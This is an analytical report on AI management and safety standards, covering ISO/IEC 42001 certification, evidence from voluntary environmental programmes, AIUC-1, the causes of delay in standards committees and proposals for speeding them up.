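An accreditation body can check a certification body's competence. In July 2026, for instance, Bureau Veritas announced that Accredia, the Italian accreditation body, had accredited it to certify AI management systems (*ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, 2026). ISO published extra requirements for auditors of these systems, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025, 19 months after the main standard. Companies had already been getting certificates for some time by then.

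### Who has certified, and why

According to the training company AI CERTs, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft announced ISO/IEC 42001 certificates within four months of each other, and Anthropic and the cybersecurity company Darktrace also have them. KPMG (2025) announced that its international body was certified in December 2025, after member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States. None of these companies mainly makes industrial machinery, so standards committees may learn little from their experience about robots or chemical plants.

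It is hard to tell how quickly certification is spreading. ISO's annual survey of certificates first covered ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition, according to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), so there is no earlier official count to compare it with. In October 2026, the Malaysian technology company Aventra put the worldwide total at fewer than 400 but gave no source. By comparison, ISO 9001 had about 1.6 million valid certificates at the end of 2025.

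Companies often seek certification to make selling easier. Large customers may spend months checking a new supplier's AI, and the supplier can use a certificate to answer some of their questions in advance. Aventra Group's *Among the Giants* (2026) claims that the company's customers can now skip these reviews. That is probably exaggerated, since a careful buyer would still want to know about the product. Airship (2026), which makes software for communicating with customers, also advertised simpler procurement when it certified. Both announcements show what suppliers think buyers value.

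The certification company DQS says that regulators and business partners increasingly expect documented evidence of responsible AI management. Some companies also hope to prepare for future laws. However, KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2025), a brochure for potential clients, acknowledges that the standard does not replace laws or regulations.

### What a certificate proves about a robot maker

Suppose a certified company makes a robot that stacks boxes on pallets. A learned vision model finds each box and also slows the arm when a person approaches.

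| Subject | What auditors can confirm about the company | What remains unproved about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Engineers considered the danger of hitting a person, and a manager accepted the remaining risk | Whether that risk is low enough |
| Data | Staff recorded where the training images came from and checked the labels | Whether the model recognises a worker crouching behind a pallet |
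| Testing | Engineers carried out the planned tests and kept the results | How often the model misses people in a customer's warehouse |
| Changes | Someone approved the latest retrained model before release | Whether it is safer than the previous model |
| Incidents | Customers can report failures, and someone investigates | Whether customers notice failures that injure nobody |

The testing row shows how large the difference can be. If engineers planned 300 tests and the model detected the person every time, an auditor could correctly conclude that they had followed the plan. But 300 consecutive successes show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model misses fewer than one person in 100. In a warehouse where people approach the robot 20 times per shift, that could still mean almost one miss every five shifts.

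A buyer should also check the certificate's scope, because it may cover only the manufacturer's customer-service software. Even if it covers the robot, the buyer still needs evidence that the robot's safety functions meet the relevant machinery standards. The certificate does give some reason to expect that the manufacturer will record and investigate failures, which could matter a good deal over the robot's lifetime.

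### The argument for adopting early

Early adopters can find faults in a standard that the drafting committee missed. For example, two robot makers might disagree about whether the standard requires a new risk assessment after a vision model is retrained. If they report this to their national standards bodies, the committee can clarify the rule in the next edition. Without early adopters, the problem might appear only after the standard is compulsory.

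Voluntary standards can also produce evidence that committees lack. If 50 manufacturers record how often their vision models miss people, and in what conditions, a committee has a much better basis for setting a limit. UL 4600, the voluntary standard for self-driving vehicles, is more likely than ISO/IEC 42001 to produce such evidence because it requires a safety case for the product. Under either standard, committees can use the evidence only if manufacturers share it, and manufacturers may not want competitors or injured workers' lawyers to see it.

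Adopting standards before a law requires them also gives auditors practice. Hartford Steam Boiler's inspectors gained decades of experience before most states regulated boilers on land. Without similar practice, a law that requires thousands of AI audits at once could leave companies waiting for a small number of qualified auditors.

Better rules and trained auditors should make a later law less expensive for companies to follow. Companies will already have done some of the work, and legislators can refer to a standard that people know how to use. The saving is smaller if the law requires something different. Early adopters of ISO/IEC 42001, for example, will have to revise their procedures if they want the legal benefits of the European standard, EN 18286.

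### The argument against

Critics of voluntary standards worry that the safest companies will join first, while the companies that most need to improve stay out. Members would then have better safety records than other companies even if the standard had no effect.

In *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), Lenox discusses three problems with self-regulation. *Adverse selection* occurs when poor performers join to improve their image. *Moral hazard* arises if members then neglect the work because nobody can see whether they do it. *Free riding* means benefiting from other companies' efforts without contributing. For example, if a few robot makers' good records persuade legislators that regulation is unnecessary, careless competitors benefit too. Nash points out in a study of trade associations' environmental codes that companies can enjoy many of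 an association's collective benefits without joining it.

A weak standard may also become hard to replace. Buyers write it into contracts, consultants sell training in it, and certified companies have a reason to oppose stricter rules that would devalue their certificates. Legislators may then adopt the familiar text because it is available. The EU avoided this by not relying on ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act.

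Researchers have tested parts of both arguments, mostly on pollution.

### Responsible Care: a programme without outside audits

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent by 1990. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of codes containing more than 100 management practices. Members had to follow the codes but could set their own targets for reducing pollution. They also assessed their own progress, and when researchers studied the programme, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

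In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used emissions reports that American law required from factories, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies. To make the comparison fair, they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and calculated each facility's expected pollution from its size and line of business.

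Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join, so the safest companies do not always join first. Large and well-known companies also joined more often, probably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

Members did not improve faster than other companies, and in the simplest comparison they improved more slowly. That difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that method can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the programme didn't help than that it made members worse.

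The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. In one of the study's models, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members after 1990, but by less than 2 points among members. Responsible Care may have drawn public pressure towards companies outside it, or members may have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier at first.

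King and Lenox contrasted this with self-regulation at American nuclear plants, where a government regulator could act against a company that ignored the industry's own inspectors. The industry body twice showed its assessments to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to a statement in the Duke Chronicle (2002). King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, and that the more successful ones often use independent checks.

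### ISO 14001: a programme with outside audits

ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is a closer model for ISO/IEC 42001. It sets out how companies should organise their environmental work but doesn't limit pollution, and outside auditors usually check whether companies follow it. In the early 2000s, adopting the standard and being audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

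Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution, of which 151 had certified by the end of 2001. They measured how long each facility was in violation of clean-air rules during 2000 and 2001. Because certification was voluntary, they estimated how likely each facility was to certify, based on factors such as its size, emissions, inspections and past violations, and adjusted the comparison for those differences.

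One study estimated that certification reduced the time facilities spent in violation by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to certify. The study estimated that about 1.8 per cent of facilities that had been in violation half the time would certify, compared with about 1 per cent of those that had always or never complied.

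The estimate depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, certified facilities were in violation 11.4 per cent of the time and others 12.5 per cent, a difference of only four days a year. One of those averages appears to be wrong, because the paper also gives 11.4 per cent for the whole sample, 96 per cent of which was uncertified. The benefit persisted under several other statistical methods, so it may well be real, but its size is uncertain.

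Potoski and Prakash suggest that outside audits stopped companies from neglecting the work and that the management system helped them discover violations. They did not test these explanations separately, and they do not claim that ISO 14001 would work if environmental law were weak. Their later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, found that certified companies also polluted less on average.

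A more recent study supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. According to ISO (2026), the Standards Council of Canada analysed data from 83 countries between 1999 and 2022 and found that a 1 per cent increase in ISO 14001 certificates was associated with a 0.14 per cent fall in greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. *ISO 14001 and greenhouse gas emissions* (2026), from the Estonian standards body EVS, describes the research as preliminary. Countries that gain certificates may also be adopting cleaner technology or stricter laws, and standards bodies have an interest in a favourable result.

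### AI companies' commitments to the White House

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting the models from theft and reporting the models' limitations. The White House did not set up a system to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

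*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions drawn from the commitments, based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

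A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it does not prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. High scores can also mislead. Some companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound because they made no models that produced either.

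The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues think the commitments probably fitted the earlier group's existing practices better, which would support the view that the most careful companies join first. But they also note that some commitments were a poor fit for companies that mostly do not develop models. Inflection, which signed in July, and Palantir, which signed in September, both scored 37 per cent.

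The study has no comparison group and no measurements from before the commitments, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. It does show that this is hard for outsiders to determine.

### How far the pollution findings apply to AI

A company that can improve its reputation by joining a programme may be tempted to do as little work as possible, whether it makes chemicals or robots. Outside audits should make that harder under ISO/IEC 42001 than it was under Responsible Care, so certified AI companies will probably keep better records and follow their own procedures more consistently.

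There is less reason to expect a similar improvement in the safety of their products. Chemical companies already knew many ways to reduce pollution, such as repairing leaks or replacing a solvent, so better management could reduce it quickly. The developers of a learned vision model may manage their work well and still have no accepted way to show that the model detects people reliably enough.

ISO 14001 operated alongside clean-air laws with detailed requirements and government inspectors. A certified facility that broke the rules risked a penalty even if its auditor had approved it. Makers of safety systems based on machine learning still lack comparable technical requirements, so an auditor can often compare a robot's performance only with the company's own target.

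Researchers would struggle even to repeat the pollution studies for industrial AI. American factories have to report their toxic emissions every year, but robot makers do not have to publish how often their vision models fail to detect people. Injuries are too rare to be a good substitute measure. King and Lenox had the same problem with chemical accidents, which is partly why they studied emissions.

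### AIUC-1: a private standard linked to insurance

AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, such as answering customers or changing records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. AIUC first announced itself publicly that July, with $15 million from investors, and Fortune (2025) reported that it wanted to provide insurance, audits and certification for agents.

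The standard has more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society, according to the security specialist Lenny Zeltser. A company that wants a certificate undergoes an audit each year, and AIUC retests its agent every quarter. The quarterly tests suit products whose behaviour may change several times between annual audits.

AIUC can also revise the standard often because it does not need a vote by national standards bodies. If attackers find a new way to make agents reveal private data, AIUC can add a control against it within months. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, has not changed since 2023, and AI Era found no revision planned for 2026.

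According to an announcement by the auditing firm Schellman, AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organisation MITRE. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, collects evidence about a company's practices. AIUC tests its agent in what the announcement calls thousands of adversarial scenarios and issues the certificate. Schellman says elsewhere that it is an independent assessor and does not advise the companies it audits.

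AIUC still has a conflict of interest. It writes the rules, runs the technical tests, decides who passes and helps to arrange the insurance. For ISO/IEC 42001, a committee writes the standard, other organisations certify companies, and separate bodies accredit the certifiers. AIUC needs its certificates to be strict enough for insurers to trust, but it also needs enough companies to pass for its business to grow.

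In February 2026 AIUC issued a policy to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with a founder, reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from false information. The company calls it the first insurance policy for an AI agent. Established insurers back the policy, so AIUC may lose less from a bad inspection than Hartford Steam Boiler did when it had to pay for an explosion itself.

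AIUC-1 has gained some recognition. The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop it, lets certified companies display the certificate in its public registry. But Zeltser notes that its eventual influence will depend on its structure, its governance and whether the market accepts it. AIUC-1 is also of little use for the palletising robot, since its controls are for software agents and the ElevenLabs policy covers financial losses rather than physical injuries.

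There seems to be no public evidence yet that certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones. Collecting it could take a while, even if certification works well. Suppose uncertified agents each cause a serious loss once in 25 years on average, and certification halves that rate. An insurer would need a year of records from roughly 1,200 agents of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If AIUC changed the standard every few months, much of that evidence would be about older versions.

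## What the cases share, and which explanations of the delay hold up

The technologies in the preceding sections that now have a consensus standard went without one for between four years and more than a century. The table leaves out the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 because they cover many technologies and so have no single date of first use. A dash means there is no clear date.

| Technology | First use | First serious accident | First voluntary rule | First consensus standard | First legal force | Years to the standard, from use / from accident |
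|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure boilers | About 1800 | 1816 | 1889 | 1915 | 1852, on steamboats | 115 / 99 |
| Factory robots | 1961 | 1979 | 1986 | 1992 | – | 31 / 13 |
| Aircraft software | About 1970 | – | 1982 | 1982 | Through certification | 12 / – |
| Programmable safety controllers | About 1980 | 1985, in medicine | 1987 | 1998 | Mostly through contracts | 18 / 13 |
| Learned components in machines and aircraft | Early 2000s, in test flights | – | 2020 | Still in draft | January 2027, in the EU | More than 20 / – |
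| Automated driving | 2020, as a public taxi service | March 2018, with a test car | 2020 | December 2024 | 2021, for lane keeping | 4 / nearly 7 |
| Humanoid robots | 2024 | – | – | 2027 at the earliest | – | 3 or more / – |

Some of these figures depend on what counts as a standard. The 1986 robot rule was already an American consensus standard, and counting it would cut the robot lags to 25 and seven years. For automated driving, the table uses ISO/PAS 8800, the first document to focus on AI, although UL 4600 covered the safety case for the whole vehicle in 2020.

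In each of the four older cases, people used the technology for more than a decade before a consensus standard covered it. Usually somebody had written a workable rule well before then, 26 years earlier for boilers and 11 for programmable controllers.

The lags seem to be getting shorter, but this is partly because technologies still without a standard have no final lag to count. Learned components have already gone longer without one than programmable controllers did. Seven technologies are too few to establish a trend, but they are enough to show weaknesses in the usual explanations for the delay.

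### Slow procedure

The required rounds of votes and comments from dozens of countries are not the main cause of delay, though critics often blame them. ISO/IEC's default periods for these rounds add up to 38 weeks, so if they were the main cause, most projects would finish in little more than a year.

ISO/IEC 27090 took far longer. This new standard gives guidance on protecting AI systems from threats such as poisoned training data and model theft. The information security committee, SC 27, began work on it in 2022, according to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on the specialist website ISO27001security. ISO/IEC (2026) published it on 14 October 2026, so the project lasted between 45 and 57 months, depending on when in 2022 it began. Voting and comment periods totalling 38 weeks would make up less than a fifth of that time.

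Much of the time came after the enquiry vote, which closed on 10 July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/IEC took another 35 weeks to register the final draft and 31 more to publish the standard, 66 weeks in total. Under the current rules these steps should take at most 40 weeks, but those rules began to apply only nine days before the standard came out.

Disagreement can also take more time than a ballot. If members discuss a committee draft at a meeting and cannot agree, the secretariat has up to 12 weeks to send out another. Members then have at least eight weeks to comment, and the secretariat has four more to compile the comments. One extra round can therefore add 24 weeks, plus the wait for the next meeting, and the rules do not limit the number of rounds.

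The other cases also suggest that ballots are a minor cause of delay. Without any voting or comment periods, the latest revision of ISO 10218 would still have taken about seven years. Ordinary ISO projects last at most about 44 months, so procedure can explain only a small part of the 31 years between the first factory robots and the standard's first edition.

Procedural delays matter much more when a law sets the deadline. ISO/IEC 27090 took 15 months to go from enquiry vote to publication, about as long as the EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules. Saving a year at this stage would barely shorten the lag between a technology's first use and its standard, but it could determine whether manufacturers have a standard when their legal duties begin.

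### Commercial interests

Committees may also be slow because their members benefit from different outcomes. A company whose method becomes the standard avoids redesigning its products and may collect licence fees, so it has a reason to keep arguing. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) measured this effect at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

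The IETF suited the question because its archives are public and its membership changed quickly. People from private organisations made up about half of its participants in 1993 and more than 80 per cent by 2001. Simcoe, an economist, collected 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. For each draft, Simcoe calculated the share of email domains on the group's mailing list that were commercial, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

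A hard technical problem might both attract companies and take longer to solve, so a simple comparison could mislead. Simcoe therefore used a second type of IETF document as a control. These documents go through the same review as standards, often in the same working group, but the IETF does not endorse them. Companies have little reason to fight over them, so the time they take is a rough measure of how long the work takes without a commercial conflict.

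Standards took 774 days on average, and the unendorsed documents took 595. The gap widened by 7.8 days for each additional percentage point of commercial participation. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies about eight more months of debate for a typical standard.

The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point, or about five months in all, when Simcoe compared documents only within the same working group. Authors sometimes give up on a controversial standard and publish it without endorsement, which could hide some of the conflict. When Simcoe corrected for this by using the wording of each first draft to predict which type of document its authors had intended, the estimate rose to 12.3 days per point, or about a year. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Simcoe 2012) also links the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain.

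It is unclear how well this result applies to safety standards. Internet companies need a common standard for their products to work together, which gives them a reason to settle their disagreements. Roberts and Ziosi point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that companies have weaker incentives to cooperate on standards that protect other people from harm. A company can sell a press camera whether or not its competitors use the same test. The effect in safety committees could therefore be larger than eight months, but no one seems to have measured it.

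Commercial opposition delayed boiler safety, but mostly in legislatures rather than in the committee that wrote the standard. Steamboat owners resisted federal laws, and state legislators refused to burden the makers and buyers of portable boilers. ASME's committee finished its work in three and a half years, even though an opponent accused it of sabotaging rival firms. In aviation, the best-documented dispute is between the FAA and EASA, two regulators that don't sell aircraft.

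Commercial interests can also end a delay. Boiler makers wanted one code when differing state laws threatened to make them build and stamp the same boiler in many ways. Makers of machinery safety systems that use machine learning now have a similar motive, because they must go through a notified body until there is a harmonised standard. Companies' interests therefore seem to explain when work on a safety standard starts better than how long the drafting takes.

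### No agreed test for a learned component

A committee can't write a useful requirement if nobody knows how to check whether a system meets it. If this is the main cause of the delay, a faster committee, or one with no commercial conflicts of interest, would have the same difficulty.

The order in which AI standards have appeared supports this explanation, because in each case much the same people, working under the same rules, made more progress on the parts they could check. JTC 21 finished its standard on quality management while its drafts on accuracy and robustness were still incomplete. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 covers class I software in the normal way but leaves class II to a specification that is not ready. The aviation draft stops at level C. The FAA has agreed on how Collins may prove that a network suggesting altitudes is safe, but an older algorithm supplies the right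 answers for that network.

*Generative AI and international standardization* (Hallensleben, 2025) describes this as normal. Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, wrote that work on standards in a new field usually starts only when research and development are reasonably mature and stable.

The older cases show that knowing how to reduce a danger is not enough to produce a timely safety standard. Congress took 35 years to require the boiler test that a Philadelphia panel had proposed, and the Kawasaki robot had a fence 11 years before the first international robot standard.

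Complete knowledge isn't always necessary for writing a standard either. IEC 61508 and DO-178 set rules for how developers work because their committees could not measure the failure rate of a complex program. That compromise is less convincing for learned components, which often have no complete specification for reviewers to check.

Suppose a committee decided that the press camera may miss no more than one hand in 1,000. Running the 3,000 or so tests would be manageable, but the committee would also have to specify the gloves, lighting, skin tones and camera angles that the images must cover, and engineers have no accepted way to show that such a list is complete.

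The committee would also have to defend the figure of one in 1,000, which is partly a judgement about how much risk workers should bear. More research won't settle that. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge argue that deciding how much bias is acceptable in AI systems is likewise an ethical question beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies. Some of what looks like missing science is therefore a decision that committees are reluctant to make, or that others would not accept from them.

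The difficulty of testing neural networks is the strongest explanation for the delay in standards for learned safety functions, but it does little to justify the delay for the equipment and procedures around them. Engineers already know how to build a conventional trip, log a system's decisions and investigate an accident, so a committee could require all of these without solving the testing problem.

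### Too few experts, or too many

A shortage of qualified people could also slow committees. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work for organisations that produce competing documents. Their case study was bias in large language models, but many of the answers were about how committees work in general.

One interviewee said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. ISO allows 36 months to take a project from acceptance to its final draft, so someone who joins at the beginning may be fully effective only for the second half.

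Attempts to include more people slowed the work. Many newcomers couldn't attend consistently, so others joined partway through and reopened points on which the committee had nearly agreed. Some also misunderstood the procedure. These accounts fit one of Simcoe's results from the IETF, where having an academic or non-profit author added about five months to the time a standard took, compared with the unendorsed documents. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to offer companies in return for their support.

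The number of experts can overstate how many people were available for each project. In January 2025 Hallensleben counted more than 140 experts in JTC 21 itself and estimated that another 1,000 to 2,000 were contributing through national committees. This was the largest standards effort in Europe to date, but it had more than 40 projects. If each of the 140 experts worked on only one, there would be three or four people per project. Hallensleben also wrote that SC 42's unfinished work was already using all the capacity of the experts available internationally.

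However, committee size alone does not predict speed. ASME's boiler committee had only a handful of members and took about 42 months. JTC 21 has hundreds of experts and took 41 months to get from the Commission's request to a cited standard on quality management. The comparison is loose because the subjects and rules were very different.

The influence of large companies explains the content of standards better than their delay. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that some companies place experts in several national committees, which lets them influence more than one country's vote. But full-time experts know the rules and attend the meetings. A committee made up only of them would probably finish sooner and produce a text that suited their employers.

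Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent from standards bodies because they had no tradition of working in them and little commercial need to learn. Hallensleben adds that these companies were concentrating on competition and did not make standards work a priority for their engineers. As a result, even a crowded committee may lack the people who know most about a new type of model.

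The interviews are good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how much delay they cause. Roberts and Ziosi deliberately chose people with varied views, so the number who mentioned a problem does not show how common it is. They also did not compare fast committees with slow ones.

### Standards that wait for other standards

One late document can delay others that use its definitions or tests. ISO/IEC 27090, for example, draws on four other standards, which cover AI terms, system life cycles, management systems and governance. The chain of dependencies is longer in functional safety, where the committees completed TR 5469 before they formally began TS 22440, and the next edition of IEC 61508 cannot be applied to class II components without TS 22440.

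The European AI committee, JTC 21, and the international one, SC 42, also depend on each other. Some experts sit on both. Hennessy and Mügge counted 40 JTC 21 projects and 82 SC 42 projects in November 2025, including published standards. About 20 of the SC 42 projects were contributing to the European harmonised standards, so a problem in one of those projects could delay work in both committees.

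When a company needs many standards at once, even a small risk of delay in each can make it likely that at least one will be late. The Commission asked for AI Act standards in ten areas. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being ready on time, and the chances were independent, there would be a 35 per cent chance of all ten being ready on time. But a shortage of experts or a difficult legal review is likely to delay several together, so the chance of having all ten on time would be somewhat higher, but a delay would tend to affect more of them.

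The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which represents businesses, thinks standards bodies make the problem worse. Its *AI governance and standards* (2025) argues that these bodies often start new projects in response to AI trends when small changes to existing standards would be enough. Every new project needs experts and has to stay consistent with the others.

Dependence on another standard rarely forces a committee to stop, though, because experts can work from drafts. ISO/PAS 8800 built on TR 5469 and came out in the same year. The next edition of IEC 61508 can apply to conventional controllers before TS 22440 is ready. The security standard ISO/IEC 27090 took another 34 months after the related management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. Boilers went without a standard for more than a century, with no such chain of dependence. Links between standards can spread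 a delay widely, but the first standard has to be late for some other reason.

### A moving target

AI may also be changing too quickly for any committee to keep up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete half the time. It expresses this length as the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A 36-month standards project therefore spans ten doublings:

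2^(36 ÷ 3.6) = 2^10 = 1,024.

Public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend continued for the length of one ISO project, they would reach about 27,600 hours, or nearly 14 years of full-time work.

This factor of about 1,000 does not measure how fast the danger from a factory safety function changes. A model with a longer time horizon can finish a bigger programming job, but the press camera must do one short job thousands of times without a mistake, so a success rate of one half would be useless. The camera's model also changes only when the manufacturer updates it, and the force of the press does not depend on the model.

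Rapid progress has more effect on what companies want to build and which risks committees study. According to Hallensleben, SC 42 set up most of its structure and programme between 2018 and 2021, before the boom in generative AI. In January 2025, JTC 21 still had no project specifically on generative AI, because the Commission had not asked for one and the existing work was urgent.

ISO/IEC 27090 suggests that a committee can adapt to some extent. Work on the standard began in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the published text covers prompt injection, an attack that uses a model's text input to make it misbehave. But ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a commentary from 2026, criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks and paying too little attention to accidents, such as design flaws and power problems. Engineers knew about these problems long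 before 2022, so the speed of AI progress does not explain why the standard gives them so little attention.

Slow-moving technologies have had long delays too. The revised European cement standard is late, and the basic danger from a robot arm was similar in 1961 and 1992. How quickly a standard becomes outdated also depends on how the committee writes it. A limit on how often a camera may miss a person can still apply after several changes of model, any one of which might make a rule about the network's structure obsolete.

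### When waiting is worthwhile

An earlier standard would not always have been better, though the argument so far assumes so. A standard written too soon can lock an industry into a poor method or shut out a better one. Some engineers still read the old line about AI in IEC 61508 as advice against using any AI above SIL 1. The rule that an emergency stop must cut a machine's power is sensible for a press, but it would make a humanoid robot fall over.

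In Simcoe's economic model of committees, members' proposals improve while they argue, so some delay is efficient. The delay becomes too long only if members want their own proposals to win and cannot easily compensate each other for giving way. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models committees in which each side holds out in the hope that the other will concede. Holding out can favour better proposals, but choosing one at random straight away is sometimes better because it avoids the delay.

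Long arguments may produce more valuable standards, but the evidence is slight. In an earlier draft of the IETF study, Simcoe (2008) found that documents with longer delays were later cited more often. But companies may have argued longer over the standards that were going to matter most, so the extra time did not necessarily improve them.

An early start may not save much time either. The ICC notes that standards written in anticipation of a technology often take longer to develop. Roberts and Ziosi advise the traditional standards bodies to concentrate on well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave the detailed tests for newer systems to more agile organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes.

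Their advice makes sense for language models that developers update every few months. It is harder to apply to factories, where a machine may use a new type of model and still need to protect workers for 20 years. Consortium tests may also carry less weight than standards do in purchase contracts or under EU product law.

The danger of acting early depends heavily on how hard the standard is to change. Suppose a type of machine injures 100 people a year. A standard issued today would prevent 40 of those injuries a year, while a better one issued next year would prevent 50. Over six years, the early standard would prevent 240 injuries if it never changed, and the later one would prevent 250, so waiting would be slightly better. But if the committee could replace the early standard with the better one after two years, the two together would prevent 280.

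A delay is more likely to be useful if people are learning something that will change the standard. In the 1830s, for example, the Franklin Institute's boiler experiments disproved popular theories that could have led to the wrong rules. By 1889, however, boiler makers had a specification and were about to start campaigning for inspection laws. The state legislators who turned them down were not waiting for experimental results.

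Outsiders could look for similar signs today. A committee that is waiting for evidence should be able to name the trials that would provide it and say roughly when they will finish, and its later drafts should reflect the results. If insurers or careful companies already use an effective precaution, the committee could at least require that one while it studies others.

Delays in setting standards can also put people at more risk in some industries than in others. When regulators refuse to certify a learned component for an airliner, passengers lose its possible benefits but are not exposed to its mistakes. In factories and on roads, the component may already be in use, so workers and the public bear the risk while a standards committee deliberates.

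Waiting for a limit on how often the press camera may miss a hand could therefore be useful, provided manufacturers are measuring the miss rate and sharing the results. The 66 weeks between the enquiry vote on ISO/IEC 27090 and its publication are harder to justify, unless the comments led to major technical changes. JTC 21's delay is the hardest to judge, because its minutes are not public.

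## Proposals for closing the gap

Standards bodies, governments and researchers have proposed seven main ways to close the gap. Some would help committees write standards faster. Public testing and shared incident reports would give committees evidence they now lack. Delaying deployment until a standard exists would protect people in the meantime.

| Proposal | Delay it addresses | Status in early December 2026 |
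|---|---|---|
| Zero drafts | Slow first drafting, narrow participation | On trial in the US, on general AI topics |
| Common specifications | No standard when a law needs one | In force under the AI Act, apparently unused; wider reform only proposed |
| Fixed goals, changeable methods | Standards that date quickly | In force for small aircraft, partial for industrial AI |
| Public testing and expertise | No agreed test, too few experts | Under way, mostly for general AI models |
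| Shared incident reports | Too little failure data | Ordered for some US road crashes in 2021, mostly planned elsewhere |
| AI help with drafting | Slow drafting and comment handling | No published trials by standards bodies |
| Deployment waits for proof | Weak pressure to find a test | In force in aviation, on paper for most robots |

### Zero drafts

Much of the work in a standards project goes into producing a first text for members to debate. NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, wants to do that work before the committee starts. For each topic, it publishes an outline, collects public comments, and then writes and revises a full draft standard, called a "zero draft". It submits this draft to a standards body as the basis for a new project.

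People can comment by email or in a listening session without joining a committee. This may help with a problem Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees described: newcomers joined a committee partway through and reopened points that members had nearly settled. NIST could hear many of those objections before a project begins.

NIST launched the pilot in March 2025 and chose two of the four topics it had offered. It released the first full draft, on public documentation for AI models and datasets, in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. The second topic, AI testing and evaluation, was still at the outline stage at the end of July. No standards body had received either document by then, so there is no evidence yet that zero drafts shorten a committee's work. In the slide deck *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who heads NIST's AI standards group, also treats the gain in speed as unproven.

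The pilot may only move the work to an earlier stage. The first draft took 16 months, and if it saves a committee 12 months, the standard will come out later than if the committee had started at once. The time is better spent if no committee was ready to start, or if several can use the same text. NIST also expects committees to change its drafts.

Zero drafts are least useful where the science is unsettled. NIST looks for topics that already have a body of research, and its testing draft will offer a general framework without specific test methods. A committee working on the press camera would still have to work out how to test it. Businesses are also concerned about overlap between NIST's AI documents and international standards, which the ICC says can occur because some of NIST's documents originate in American laws or executive orders. NIST says it adjusted the pilot's topics to reduce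 overlap with existing projects.

### Common specifications and the EU's reform

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the European Commission write its own technical requirements, called *common specifications*, if the European standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or produce an inadequate standard. The Commission must also not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable time. A company that follows the common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A company may use a different method if it can show that the result is at least as good.

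CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline for the AI Act's standards, but the Commission does not appear to have used its power to write specifications itself for high-risk AI. It has used a similar power for medical tests. Its 2022 specifications for high-risk blood tests set how many samples the maker of an HIV test must try and how accurate the results must be. This was feasible because laboratories can establish which samples contain the virus.

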